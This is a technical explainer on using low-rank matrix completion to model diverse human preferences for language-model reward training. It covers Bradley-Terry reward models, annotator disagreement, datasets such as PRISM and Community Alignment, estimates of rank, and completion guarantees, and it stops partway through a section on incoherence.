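# Recovering diverse human preferences from sparse feedback with low-rank completion methods

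## Preference data as a table with most cells empty

Low-rank completion estimates what many different people prefer when each has answered only a few questions. It assumes that preferences vary along a small number of shared dimensions, so a few answers from one person, combined with everyone else's, are enough to predict most of the answers that person never gave. Recommender systems made the technique familiar by using it to predict how people would rate films they had not seen. Researchers now apply it to language models because developers tune these models on the judgements of people who often disagree.

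### From comparisons to scores

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text plausibly, but not which continuations a person would find helpful. Developers usually add this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They sample two or more responses to a prompt, ask an annotator to pick the best, and repeat this thousands or hundreds of thousands of times. They use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict human preference. Then they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

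Training the reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes it as the backbone of reward modelling. If r(x, a) is the score of response a to prompt x, the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a person prefers a to b at

```
P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))
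```

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, rising to 88% for a 2-point difference and 95% for 3. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because only the difference matters. Training fits the scores by minimizing the sum of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over all comparisons, as *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes. Each term is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher, and grows roughly linearly with the gap when the rejected response scores higher.

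Some developers skip the separate network and tune the language model on the comparisons directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that this method relies on the same assumptions, because the tuned model implicitly defines a reward.

One of those assumptions is that preferences are never circular, since a single number per response puts all responses in order. The formula also has no term for the person answering, so it assumes that who answers makes no difference.

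### What a pooled reward model does with disagreement

A pooled reward model is trained on everyone's judgements together. Suppose 100 people judge the same comparison and 70 of them pick the first response. Li and colleagues prove that a pooled model flexible enough to fit the data will give that response a probability of exactly 70%, which means a score lead of about 0.85. The same figure could come from 100 people who would each pick the first response seven times in ten, or from 70 who always pick it and 30 who never do. Without knowing who made each judgement, we can't tell these cases apart from the data, and the Bradley-Terry model represents both as the first case.

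When preferences split evenly, pooling them produces a tie. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants a formal answer and another who wants a casual one. The pooled scores for the two answers are nearly equal, and neither user gets what they want. When the split is uneven, the prediction is less accurate for the smaller group. If 80% of people always choose one response and 20% always choose the other, the pooled prediction of 80% is off by 20 points for the majority and 80 points for the minority. Li and colleagues show that the minority's error grows as the majority gets larger.

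A reward model trained on conflicting judgements "is performing an act of aggregation", as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) puts it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. They give the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly while the students who needed the information lose a great deal, but the training data doesn't capture this difference because comparisons record which response someone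 picked and not how much the choice mattered.

This matters because annotators often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. After setting aside pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so, they found opposed preferences on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. When they sorted samples of these disagreements by hand, differing tastes in length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. These shares are rough because the samples were small and the categories overlap, but they suggest that disagreement isn't mainly noise.

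The same study measured how reward models score such pairs. One model, trained on combined helpfulness ratings from a five-point scale, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was still 1.34 points, well above the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

Pluralistic reward modelling represents differences between people instead of averaging them away. It serves the broader aim of pluralistic alignment, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) defines as treating disagreement as part of the target. The paper distinguishes several forms of pluralistic alignment and separates it from personalisation, which concerns whether a response suits one particular individual. Predicting one user well is no evidence that a system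 represents a population. Low-rank methods combine elements of both, since they learn a separate reward function for each person from everybody's answers.

### The preference table

To represent differences between annotators, the data must record who made each choice. The data then forms a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each comparison. Each cell stands for one person's leaning on one comparison, which is the score of the first response minus the score of the second under that person's own reward function. The leaning can't be observed directly, and the annotator's choice is a single noisy indication of it, drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) represent the data this way, as a table of zeros and ones sampled from an underlying table of probabilities.

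Most of the table is empty. It is easiest to see how empty in PRISM, a dataset that appears throughout this literature. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including UK and US samples matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then talked to language models, ideally in six conversations: two about anything, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community.

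Each participant opened a conversation with a prompt of their own. Up to four of 21 models replied, and the participant rated every reply on a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The top-rated model carried on the conversation and offered two replies at each further turn, which the participant rated in the same way. The result was 8,011 conversations with 27,172 rated turns and 68,371 rated replies. (Two years later 530 of the participants came back to test personalised models, the subject of Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*.)

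Those totals amount to little data per person. Kirk and colleagues report that only 1,396 participants had a conversation, and they averaged 5.7 conversations each. That makes about 49 ratings per person, many of them for competing replies to the same prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report a median of 19 comparisons per annotator. When Bose and colleagues used PRISM, they dropped people with fewer than six conversations and held out half of each remaining person's data for testing, which left fewer than four training examples per person.

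How these answers are spread across the table matters more than how many there are. Because participants wrote their own prompts, each prompt in PRISM has exactly one annotator. If each rated turn is a column, the table has 1,396 rows and 27,172 columns, or about 38 million cells. Only one cell in each column is filled, which is about seven in every ten thousand. A column with one answer doesn't show how people differ on that comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues concluded that their method could not use PRISM as it stood. They used language models to simulate annotators until each prompt had 50 judgements, so their PRISM results are partly about simulated people.

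A reward model that works from the text can avoid some of this by treating similar prompts as if they shared a column. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of prompts with the same meaning, including "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked. Differences between people persisted within such clusters.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues built a newer dataset, Community Alignment, partly to supply the missing overlap. Their own comparison sets it beside PRISM and HH, an older dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness:

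| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Separates annotators | no | yes | yes |

HH cannot be arranged as a preference table because it does not separate one annotator's answers from another's. Even in Community Alignment, a column with ten answers is blank for 99.7% of the annotators.

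### Rank and factorisation

The empty cells can't be filled in unless the rows have something in common. Suppose responses differ only in brevity and formality. Each comparison can then be described by how much briefer and how much more formal the first response is than the second. Comparison 1 is (1, 0), meaning the first response is briefer and equally formal. Comparison 2 is (0, 1), and comparison 3 is (1, 1).

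Ana's leaning is 2 on comparison 1 and −1 on comparison 2, so she likes brevity and somewhat dislikes formality. On comparison 3, where the first response is both briefer and more formal, her leaning must be 2 − 1 = 1, and nobody has to ask her. By the Bradley-Terry formula she picks the first response 88% of the time in comparison 1, 27% in comparison 2 and 73% in comparison 3. Two more people complete the table:

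| | Weight on brevity | Weight on formality | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rank of a table is the smallest number of shared components needed to build every row as a weighted sum. The three right-hand columns form a table of rank two. Two components, (1, 0, 1) for brevity and (0, 1, 1) for formality, are enough, and one is too few because Ben's row is not a multiple of Ana's.

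Factorisation splits a table into a list of user weights and a list of components. Bose and colleagues write it as P = WR, where W has one row for each person and R has one row for each component. This saves very few numbers in a nine-cell table, but a great many in real data. A table of 1,000 people and 10,000 comparisons has ten million cells, but at rank five it can be written with five numbers per person and five per comparison, 55,000 in all.

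A table can be split into components, each capturing as much as possible of what the earlier ones left, and the singular values measure how much each component captures. For the table above they are 3.87, 2.65 and 0. Their squares are 15, 7 and 0, which add up to 22, the sum of the squares of the nine entries. The best single component therefore accounts for 15/22 of the table, or 68%, and the best two account for all of it. Singular values in real data are never exactly zero, so we look at how fast they fall.

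The components from this calculation each mix brevity and formality. The first is proportional to (1, 1, 2), which is brevity plus formality, and the second to (1, −1, 0), which is brevity minus formality.

A pooled reward model is also a table of this kind. It gives everyone the same scores, so all its rows are identical and its rank is one. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each answered every comparison many times and a pooled model fitted the results, the shared row would be about (0.52, 0.52, 0.98), which is close to half of the first component and none of the second. Ana and Ben are on opposite sides of the second component, so the pooled row wrongly predicts that Ana will usually pick the more formal response and Ben the briefer one. Adding a second component, and letting each person weight the two differently, corrects both errors.

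### Three premises

The argument for low-rank methods is that the same repair works for large numbers of real people, with only a handful of answers from each. This argument depends on three premises.

1. The preference table of real people is approximately low-rank.
2. A low-rank table can be recovered from few answers per person.
3. The recovered table represents everyone who matters.

The first is a factual claim about people, and papers in the field often start from it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) presents it as an observation from recent work. Shenfeld and colleagues call it an assumption and cite a study of musical taste that uses a five-factor model.

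The second is partly mathematical, and it depends on which cells are full and what is in them. Ana's third leaning followed from two exact numbers, but real annotators supply clicks, and two clicks would have told us very little about it. It also depends on whether the components are already known. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to place a new user once the components are fixed, but finding the components takes many people's answers, preferably to the same questions.

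The third premise involves a judgement about whose preferences matter, and it can fail even when the other two hold. Completion methods are typically designed to keep the total error across the table small. If 20 of 1,000 annotators share a taste that nobody else has, dropping the component that describes it adds very little to that error, so a method can still have high overall accuracy while being wrong about those 20 people.

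## What low rank means and whether human preferences have it

The first premise, that real people's preference table is approximately low-rank, could refer to any of three tables: the annotators' underlying leanings, their probabilities of picking the first response, or the answers they actually gave. These tables can have very different ranks, and researchers who report a small number of components did not all analyze the same one.

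### Scores, probabilities and answers

S is the table of leanings, or scores, and A is the table of answers. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each score in S into a probability, and the matching answer in A is a random draw with that probability. The low-rank assumption is about S, but researchers see only some of the cells in A.

To see how far apart S and A can be, suppose that people differ only in how long they like an answer to be. Annotator i likes length i best. Comparison j always sets an answer of length j against the same one-line refusal, and annotator i's leaning towards the answer is s(i, j) = 1/2 − (i − j)². For four annotators and four comparisons, the scores are:

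| | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −8.5 |
| Annotator 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Annotator 3 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Annotator 4 | −8.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying out the square gives 1/2 − i² + 2ij − j². Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same three components, (1, 1, 1, …), (1, 2, 3, …) and (1, 4, 9, …), and annotator i's weights on them are 1/2 − i², 2i and −1. The rank is three, and would still be three with a thousand annotators and a thousand lengths.

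The only positive scores are on the diagonal. If everyone picks whichever response they lean towards, the answers are 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, so each annotator likes one thing that nobody else likes. No row of this table is a combination of the others, so its rank equals the number of annotators. With a thousand annotators, the scores still have rank three, but the answers have rank one thousand. The probabilities are 62% on the diagonal, 38% one step away, 3% two steps away and almost zero beyond that, and with four annotators their table also has full rank, which is four.

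One number, their ideal length, completely describes each person, even though they appear to have nothing in common if you look only at their answers. The example also shows that the number of components can exceed the number of traits. Length is the only trait here, but it takes three components because people want a particular amount of it, not as much as possible.

The scores can also have a higher rank than the answers. If everybody prefers the first response in every comparison, but by amounts that vary at random from cell to cell, the scores have full rank while the answers are all 1 and have rank one. Noise can raise the rank of the answers too. If everybody is indifferent about everything, the scores are all zero (rank zero) and the probabilities are all 50% (rank one), but the answers are coin flips, which almost certainly have full rank.

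So it matters whether a few components of a table of answers stand out from the rest, but we learn very little from the table's exact rank.

### Variance retained and prediction error

One way to measure this is the share of the table's variance that the first k components retain, computed from the squared singular values. In the table of Ana, Ben and Chloe, one component retains 15/22 of the variance. A table's approximate rank is then the smallest k that retains a chosen share, such as 90%.

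A table of coin flips provides a baseline for this share. With 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of flips coded as +1 and −1, the largest component retains about 0.4% of the variance, and it takes about 510 components to retain 90%. Real answers are also partly random. If every leaning in a table is either +1 or −1, people choose the response they lean towards 73% of the time, and knowing the probabilities exactly would explain only 21% of the variance in the answers. A large share of unexplained variance is therefore not evidence against low-rank scores.

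The other approach is to hide some of the answers, fit k components to the rest, and measure how well they predict the hidden ones. The approximate rank is the k at which the error on the hidden answers stops falling. Noise affects this estimate less, because a component that only fits noise in the visible answers doesn't help predict the hidden ones.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose that in half of all comparisons one response contains a plain mistake, and every annotator has a leaning of 5 towards the correct one. The other half are matters of style, on which half of the annotators have a leaning of +1 and the other half −1. The score table has rank two. Its first component, the shared dislike of mistakes, retains 25/26 of the variance, or 96%, so by most thresholds the table is approximately rank one. But a rank-one model predicts a tie on every question of style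 and gets 75% of choices right on average. Adding the second component, which has 4% of the variance but contains all of the disagreement between annotators, raises this to 86%.

This happens because variance depends on how strong the leanings are, while a choice depends mostly on their direction. Agreement also inflates the variance retained. If we subtract each column's average first, the comparisons with mistakes, on which everyone agrees, become columns of zeros, and the one remaining component accounts for all the variance. Film ratings also vary partly for reasons other than personal taste, since most viewers like certain films and some viewers rate everything highly. A claim that a few components explain most of people's preferences is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the shared preferences were removed first.

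Prediction error also has a weakness, because the k that predicts best depends on the amount of data as well as on people's preferences. Each extra component adds another weight to estimate for every person from the same few answers. With ten answers per person, including a real component can make predictions worse, while with a thousand it may help.

### Why large tables tend to be nearly low-rank

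Tables of very different kinds are close to low-rank, including film ratings, medical records and gene data. Udell and Townsend (2017) look for a general reason in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* They use a third and stricter measure of closeness, the ε-rank, which is the smallest rank of any table that differs from the original by at most ε in every cell.

They assume that each row and column has hidden traits, possibly thousands, and that each cell's value is a smooth function of its row's and column's traits. This doesn't require people to combine the traits by weighting and adding them.

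1. Approximate the smooth function by a polynomial. Each term of a polynomial is something about the row multiplied by something about the column, so the table becomes a sum of components. There may be an astronomical number of them.
2. Project the rows' and columns' lists of numbers at random onto far fewer dimensions. By a result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this approximately preserves the products between them, and the number of dimensions it takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows and columns.

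The ε-rank of the resulting table grows logarithmically with the size of the data, so doubling the number of people adds only a fixed number of components.

Udell and Townsend call this bad news for people who look for meaning in low-rank structure. A researcher who finds few components in film ratings may conclude that films have a few meaningful genres, but the ratings could have few components however many genres there are. Their own simulation illustrates the problem. They placed the rows and columns at random points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions and set each cell to exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the two points. In their larger tables, at the looser error tolerances, the number of components grew roughly logarithmically. But the table is nearly low-rank because random points in 1,000 dimensions are all about equally far apart, which makes nearly every cell close to 0.135,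 typically within about 0.01.

When there are only a few traits, the first step is enough on its own. Udell and Townsend show that for one trait and a function whose derivatives never exceed M, about log(2M/ε) components suffice for an error of ε. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is a little over five, so a researcher who finds six components might be seeing the effect of six traits or of only one.

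The logarithmic result tells us less about preference tables than the paper's title suggests, because its bound on the rank contains very large constants. Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, found the proof correct but the accompanying claim, that the rank no longer depends on the number of hidden traits, wrong. The bound depends on that number through two constants, each larger than mᵐ for m traits, and grows with the square of those constants. With ten traits, each constant is more than ten billion.

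Budzinskiy proves that the dependence disappears for some narrower kinds of function, including functions of the distance between the two points, which covers the simulation above. Even then, the bound on rank is large. In the simplest case, where a cell is the product of the two lists of traits, the bound for an error of 0.1 is no better than the trivial one (a table's rank never exceeds its number of rows) until the table has 18,964 rows. It allows a rank of 21,713 at 100,000 rows and 38,291 at a billion.

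PRISM and Community Alignment each have fewer than 4,000 annotators. At that size, the general theory gives no reason to expect six components, or even six hundred, to be enough. If the singular values of a real preference table fell sharply after the first few, that would be an empirical finding about people and the questions they answered.

Whether a table counts as low-rank also depends on the measure. Consider again the table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Udell and Townsend prove a bound on the rank needed to approximate an arbitrary table to within a given error in every cell. For an error of 0.1, the bound falls below the number of rows once this table has more than about 87,000 rows. By variance retained, the same table is as far from low-rank as a table can be, because all its singular values equal 1 and retaining 90% of the variance takes 90% of the components. The approximation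 is close in each cell, but a row has a single 1 and tens of thousands of zeros, and small errors on the zeros can add up to far more than the 1.

### Published counts of components

Published counts range from six to 50, mainly because the researchers counted different things. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) identifies 21 categories of preference. Shenfeld and colleagues chose six basis reward functions for PRISM. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) groups users around 50 prototypes.

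| Count | What the researchers analysed | Whose rows |
|---|---|---|
| 21 categories | Reasons for choices, which GPT-4o wrote and sorted | Real choices, but no row per person |
| 6 components | Answers to comparisons, with about 3% of cells filled | GPT-4o playing PRISM participants |
| 50 prototypes | Numerical encodings of written preference descriptions | A model's descriptions of real users |

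**The canonical basis.** This result sounds the most like a direct answer to whether human preferences are low rank. According to the abstract, 21 categories out of nearly 5,000 distinct preferences capture over 89% of "preference variation across individuals". The paper compares these categories to the Big Five personality traits and to eigenfaces, a small set of standard faces that a computer can use to approximate most others.

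The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues kept 18,319 English, single-turn conversations in which the visitor had picked a winner. They showed GPT-4o each conversation along with the visitor's choice and asked for the likely reasons behind it. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that each appeared in at least 1% of the conversations. Together, these contain over 89% of the 4,469 reasons.

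The 89% is a share of labels, and the paper doesn't decompose a table with a row for each person. Clarity appears in 48% of the conversations, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. If everybody wants clear and accurate answers, those reasons will appear often without explaining any differences between people. If everyone weighted the 21 categories identically, the preference table would have rank one and the share would still be 89%. The 1% cut-off also removes unusual preferences before anyone measures how much they matter.

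As a check with people, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 raters Chatbot Arena conversations and the winning answers, and asked why someone had preferred the winner. The raters selected the reason GPT-4o had written for that conversation more than 70% of the time, and "other" only 8% of the time. This is decent evidence that a short vocabulary covers most of the reasons people would give for a choice. But the raters were explaining strangers' choices, so their answers don't show how much people's choices differ.

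If people's preferences were weighted sums of 21 measurable qualities, the score table would have rank at most 21. The paper suggests modelling users this way in future work. It also reports that the mix of reasons changes with the topic; humour matters much more in the arts than in computing questions, where it hardly features. This could raise the rank. If how much someone likes brevity in code doesn't predict how much they like it in stories, brevity needs two components.

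**Six basis reward functions.** Shenfeld and colleagues decomposed a table with people as rows and comparisons as columns. Their method, PReF, learns basis reward functions from such a table, and they tested how the number of functions affected its accuracy. They measured accuracy by ROC AUC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a model that perfectly separates preferred from rejected responses. With 40 answers from each new user, ROC AUC improved up to six functions and only slightly after that. A plot of the 50 largest values in the table's spectrum also bent at about six, so the two measures of approximate rank agreed. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that others could use the spectrum to choose the number of functions without a lengthy search.

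However, GPT-4o filled in the rows in place of the PRISM participants. It received each participant's survey answers and predicted which of two responses that person would prefer. To make the pairs, the researchers selected 2,262 controversial prompts, took an existing response to each, and had another model rewrite it to suit a randomly chosen participant. They collected 50 simulated judgements of each pair, or about 110,000 answers in total, which filled 3% of the full table.

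One language model, GPT-4o, therefore produced every row. Its instructions included the participant's age, religion, stated values and other details, along with eight survey ratings of how much the participant cared about factuality, creativity, safety and similar qualities. If it relied mainly on those ratings, the table would have about eight components, whatever the participants would have chosen themselves. The bend at six may therefore reflect how GPT-4o uses a profile rather than how the participants' preferences vary.

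There are two smaller reservations. The budget of 40 answers limits how many components are worth including, so six is the best number for that budget but may be too low for the simulated population. A spectrum calculated with 97% of the cells empty also depends on how the calculation fills or skips them.

P-GenRM is a reward model that uses a few of a user's past choices to write a description of what that person seems to want in the current situation. It then writes criteria and scores the responses against them. To borrow information from similar users, the researchers converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They stacked the embeddings into a table and plotted how much of its variance the leading components retained. The curves for Chatbot Arena and PRISM users flattened enough by 50 components that the researchers chose 50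 prototypes.

The descriptions are of real people, 131 from Chatbot Arena and 720 from PRISM in the benchmark they used. But the columns of this table are dimensions of an embedding, and no cell records which response anyone preferred. One person can also have several rows, because the description changes with the question. The curves show that descriptions written by one model in one format vary in a limited number of ways, which would probably be true even if the people described had little in common.

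A prototype isn't a component either. It is the centre of a cluster, and 50 clusters can sit along a single line, as they would if people differed only in their ideal length of answer. Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy with different numbers of prototypes:

| Prototypes | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 72.7% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| PRISM | 65.3% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.2% |

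The standard errors are about 1.7 points for Chatbot Arena and 0.7 for PRISM. Using 50 prototypes probably helps on PRISM compared with none, but the results can't distinguish 50 from 100 or 125.

### Simulated users with a known rank

Many tests of low-rank methods use simulated users because a simulation can fill every cell of the preference matrix. In some of these datasets, the designers chose the rank.

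*PersonalLLM* (2024) is the clearest case of building the low-rank assumption into simulated users. It starts with ten publicly available reward models and represents each user as ten weights. A user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores, so the score table has a rank of at most ten, however many users there are. The approximate rank may be lower still, because reward models tend to agree about which responses are good and bad. The designers hoped the models would differ more when all the responses were good.

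Bose and colleagues generated 2,000 users from this recipe, with a setting that controls how evenly each user spreads their weight across the reward models. At one extreme, almost every user follows a single reward model, so the population consists of ten types of user. At the other, the weights are more mixed and the users are more alike. The setting changes how much users disagree, but it doesn't change the limit of ten.

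The Attributes dataset, which Shenfeld and colleagues made to test PReF, has a similar limit. They chose seven attributes with two directions each:

- length (verbose or concise)
- formality (formal or informal)
- humour (humorous or serious)
- elicitation (engaging or unengaging)
- politeness (polite or rude)
- enthusiasm (enthusiastic or demure)
- confidence (confident or uncertain)

Each user in this dataset is a pair of traits from different attributes, such as concise and polite, and there are 84 such pairs. GPT-4o judged 100 comparisons for each user, with instructions to prefer that user's two traits, so the table has no missing entries, which is rare. But if GPT-4o scores responses by adding up the two traits and its own general sense of quality, the rank is at most eight. PReF used eight basis reward functions on this dataset. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to label the directions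 PReF had learned, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". This is good evidence that the method can find structure that exists in the data, but it isn't evidence about whether real people's preferences have such structure.

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tried to make simulated people more varied. They started with records of real individuals from a US census survey, added personality scores, values and quirks, and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle. This procedure produced 1,586 personas and does not fix a number of components. For each persona and prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer without seeing the profile and then rewrote it to suit the persona. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the preferred one. When a model played the persona and chose an answer, it agreed with the recorded preference 96% of the time.

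This solves one problem but creates others. Each rewritten answer is tailored to one persona, so the dataset doesn't include several personas' opinions of the same pair, which a rank estimate needs. Every row also depends on GPT-4 again. In the human check, 80 participants each played one of 20 personas, and Castricato and colleagues found substantial agreement between their choices and GPT-4's. So people and models have similar ideas of what a described character would like. But real people may have tastes that no description of them mentions, and other studies have found that simulated users differ from real ones in other ways too.

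Simulated datasets can test whether an algorithm recovers a low-rank table, because we know the right answer. For the same reason, they can't show that human preferences are low-rank. If the designer built the data from ten components, finding ten shows only that the algorithm recovered them. If a language model supplied the opinions, the number of components describes the language model rather than people.

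### Estimating the rank from real people

None of these analyses decomposed a table in which many real people had judged the same comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues call collecting such data an important goal, and Community Alignment partly meets it.

Bose and colleagues come closest to estimating the rank of real annotators' preferences. They fitted low-rank reward models to 1,286 PRISM participants and to 40 annotators who had each compared about 4,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries on average. Their model works from the text, so the annotators didn't need to have judged the same items. They tried values from 2 to 50 for the number of components and chose one by cross-validation, but they don't report which. Their model predicted both groups' preferences better than a pooled reward model did, which suggests that more than one component is useful but doesn't show how many are needed.

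A more direct estimate would need a complete block of answers, with the same annotators judging the same comparisons. Researchers could calculate the block's singular values, then shuffle the answers to each comparison among the annotators and calculate them again. Shuffling preserves the overall popularity of each response but breaks any connection between one person's answers. Components with clearly larger singular values in the real block than in the shuffled ones would reflect consistent differences between people.

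The block would have to be large. With 100 annotators, 100 comparisons and answers coded as +1 and −1, noise alone produces singular values of up to about 20. Suppose that a taste splits the annotators evenly, with leanings of +1 and −1, but matters on only 4 of the 100 comparisons. Its singular value would be about 9, so the noise would hide it. With 1,000 annotators and 1,000 comparisons, a taste that matters on 4% of the comparisons would have a singular value of about 92 and would stand out from the noise, which reaches about 63. The count from a small block is therefore a minimum, because it misses tastes that affect few comparisons, even when they split the annotators evenly.

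## How missing answers are recovered and how many are needed

Even if people's preferences form a low-rank table, a completion method is useful only if it can recover that table from the few answers each person gives. It needs at least as many answers in total as the table has unknowns.

### Counting the unknowns

A table with m annotators, n comparisons and rank r is the product of m × r user weights and r × n component values. These numbers aren't all free, because different factorisations give the same table. If we double a component and halve everyone's weight on it, no cell changes. More generally, we can replace the r components with any r independent mixtures of them, and it takes r² numbers to describe such a change. The number of unknowns is therefore

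```
mr + rn − r² = r(m + n − r)
```

A rank-6 table with 1,000 annotators and 10,000 comparisons has 65,964 unknowns. The table has ten million cells, so in principle 0.66% of them could determine the rest. That is about 66 answers per annotator, and the median annotator in Community Alignment gave 67.

Only six of those 66 answers are needed to estimate the annotator's own weights. The other 60 help estimate the components, which all annotators share. Low-rank methods therefore need few answers from each person only when many people answer questions from the same limited set. With the same comparisons, the number of answers needed per annotator falls to 12 with 10,000 annotators and to just over six with a million. With 1,000 annotators and 20,000 comparisons, it rises to 126.

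### Why the count is only a minimum

The figure of 66 assumes that every answer is an exact leaning and that the answers fall in the best possible cells. Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak (2015) worked out which cells those are in *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*. Each comparison has r unknown component values, so we need at least r answers to complete its column. If we already know everyone's user weights, exactly r answers are enough. But fitting the r values uses all of those answers, so the column gives us no information about the weights unless it has another answer to check them against.

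At rank six, the arrangement with the fewest answers has seven for each of 5,964 comparisons and six for each of the other 4,036, a total of 65,964. The checks also must not duplicate each other, so any k of the seven-answer comparisons must involve at least k/6 + 6 different annotators. These conditions leave a finite number of possible tables, and a few more answers are enough to identify the right one.

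Random answers are less efficient. If 65,964 of them were spread over 10,000 comparisons, about 14 comparisons would get none and about 3,550 would get fewer than six. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues prove that random answers determine almost every table once each column has enough. For 95% confidence in this example, their formula gives 131 answers per comparison, or about 1,310 per annotator. That is sufficient, but fewer may be enough.

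Real answers are also clicks, not exact measurements of a leaning. Estimating one person's leaning of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 20 independent answers to the same comparison. Applying that ratio to every unknown in the table gives a rough estimate of 1.3 million answers, or about 1,320 per annotator. Accepting a typical error of 1 would reduce this to about 330 per annotator, which is still far above 66.

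### Minimising the sum of the singular values

In *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, Candès and Recht (2008) complete a table by finding the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, among all those that match the known cells. The more obvious choice is the table with the lowest rank, but they explain that finding it is impractical because the running time of every known exact method grows doubly exponentially with the size of the table. Minimising the nuclear norm is a convex problem, so an algorithm that keeps improving its solution can't get stuck at a table that is best only among its neighbours.

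A two-by-two table shows how nuclear norm minimisation works and how it can fail. Suppose the first row is (1, 1) and the second is (1, ?). The nuclear norm is smallest when the missing cell is 1, which gives a table of rank one. But if the first row is (1, 2) and the second is (2, ?), the table has rank one when the missing cell is 4, with a nuclear norm of 5. The norm is smallest, at 4, when the cell is 1, so minimisation produces a table of rank two.

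Candès and Recht proved that such failures are rare in large tables with enough known cells. For most n × n tables of low rank r, minimising the nuclear norm recovers every cell exactly, with high probability, from about n^1.2 r log n random cells. *Relative Error Bound Analysis for Nuclear Norm Regularized Matrix Completion* (2015) traces the later improvements. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (Candès and Tao, 2009) reduced the power of n from 1.2 to 1 but increased the logarithmic factor, giving nr log⁶ n under stricter assumptions. *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (Recht, 2009) reduced this to nr log² n with weaker assumptions and a much shorter proof.

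These results describe how the number of answers needed grows, but they can't be used to decide how large a real dataset should be. Recht's bound has an explicit constant of 32. For our table of ten million cells, the bound is about 207 million random answers, even in the most favourable case. For a square table of rank six, it falls below the total number of cells only when the table has more than about 51,000 rows and as many columns.

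### Incoherence

All of these theorems exclude some low-rank tables. Candès and Recht's example is a table with a 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. It has rank one, but if we see a random 90% of its cells, there is a 10% chance that we see only zeros and cannot tell that the table contains a 1. Similarly, if one annotator has preferences and everyone else is indifferent to everything, we can learn that annotator's row only by asking about nearly all of it.

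The theorems require the components to be spread over many rows and columns, a property called incoherence. To measure it, scale each component's pattern across the n rows so that its squares add up to 1, with the patterns at right angles to each other. If u(i, k) is row i's entry in pattern k, the coherence of the rows is

```
μ = (n / r) × the largest value, over all rows i, of u(i,1)² + … + u(i,r)²
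```

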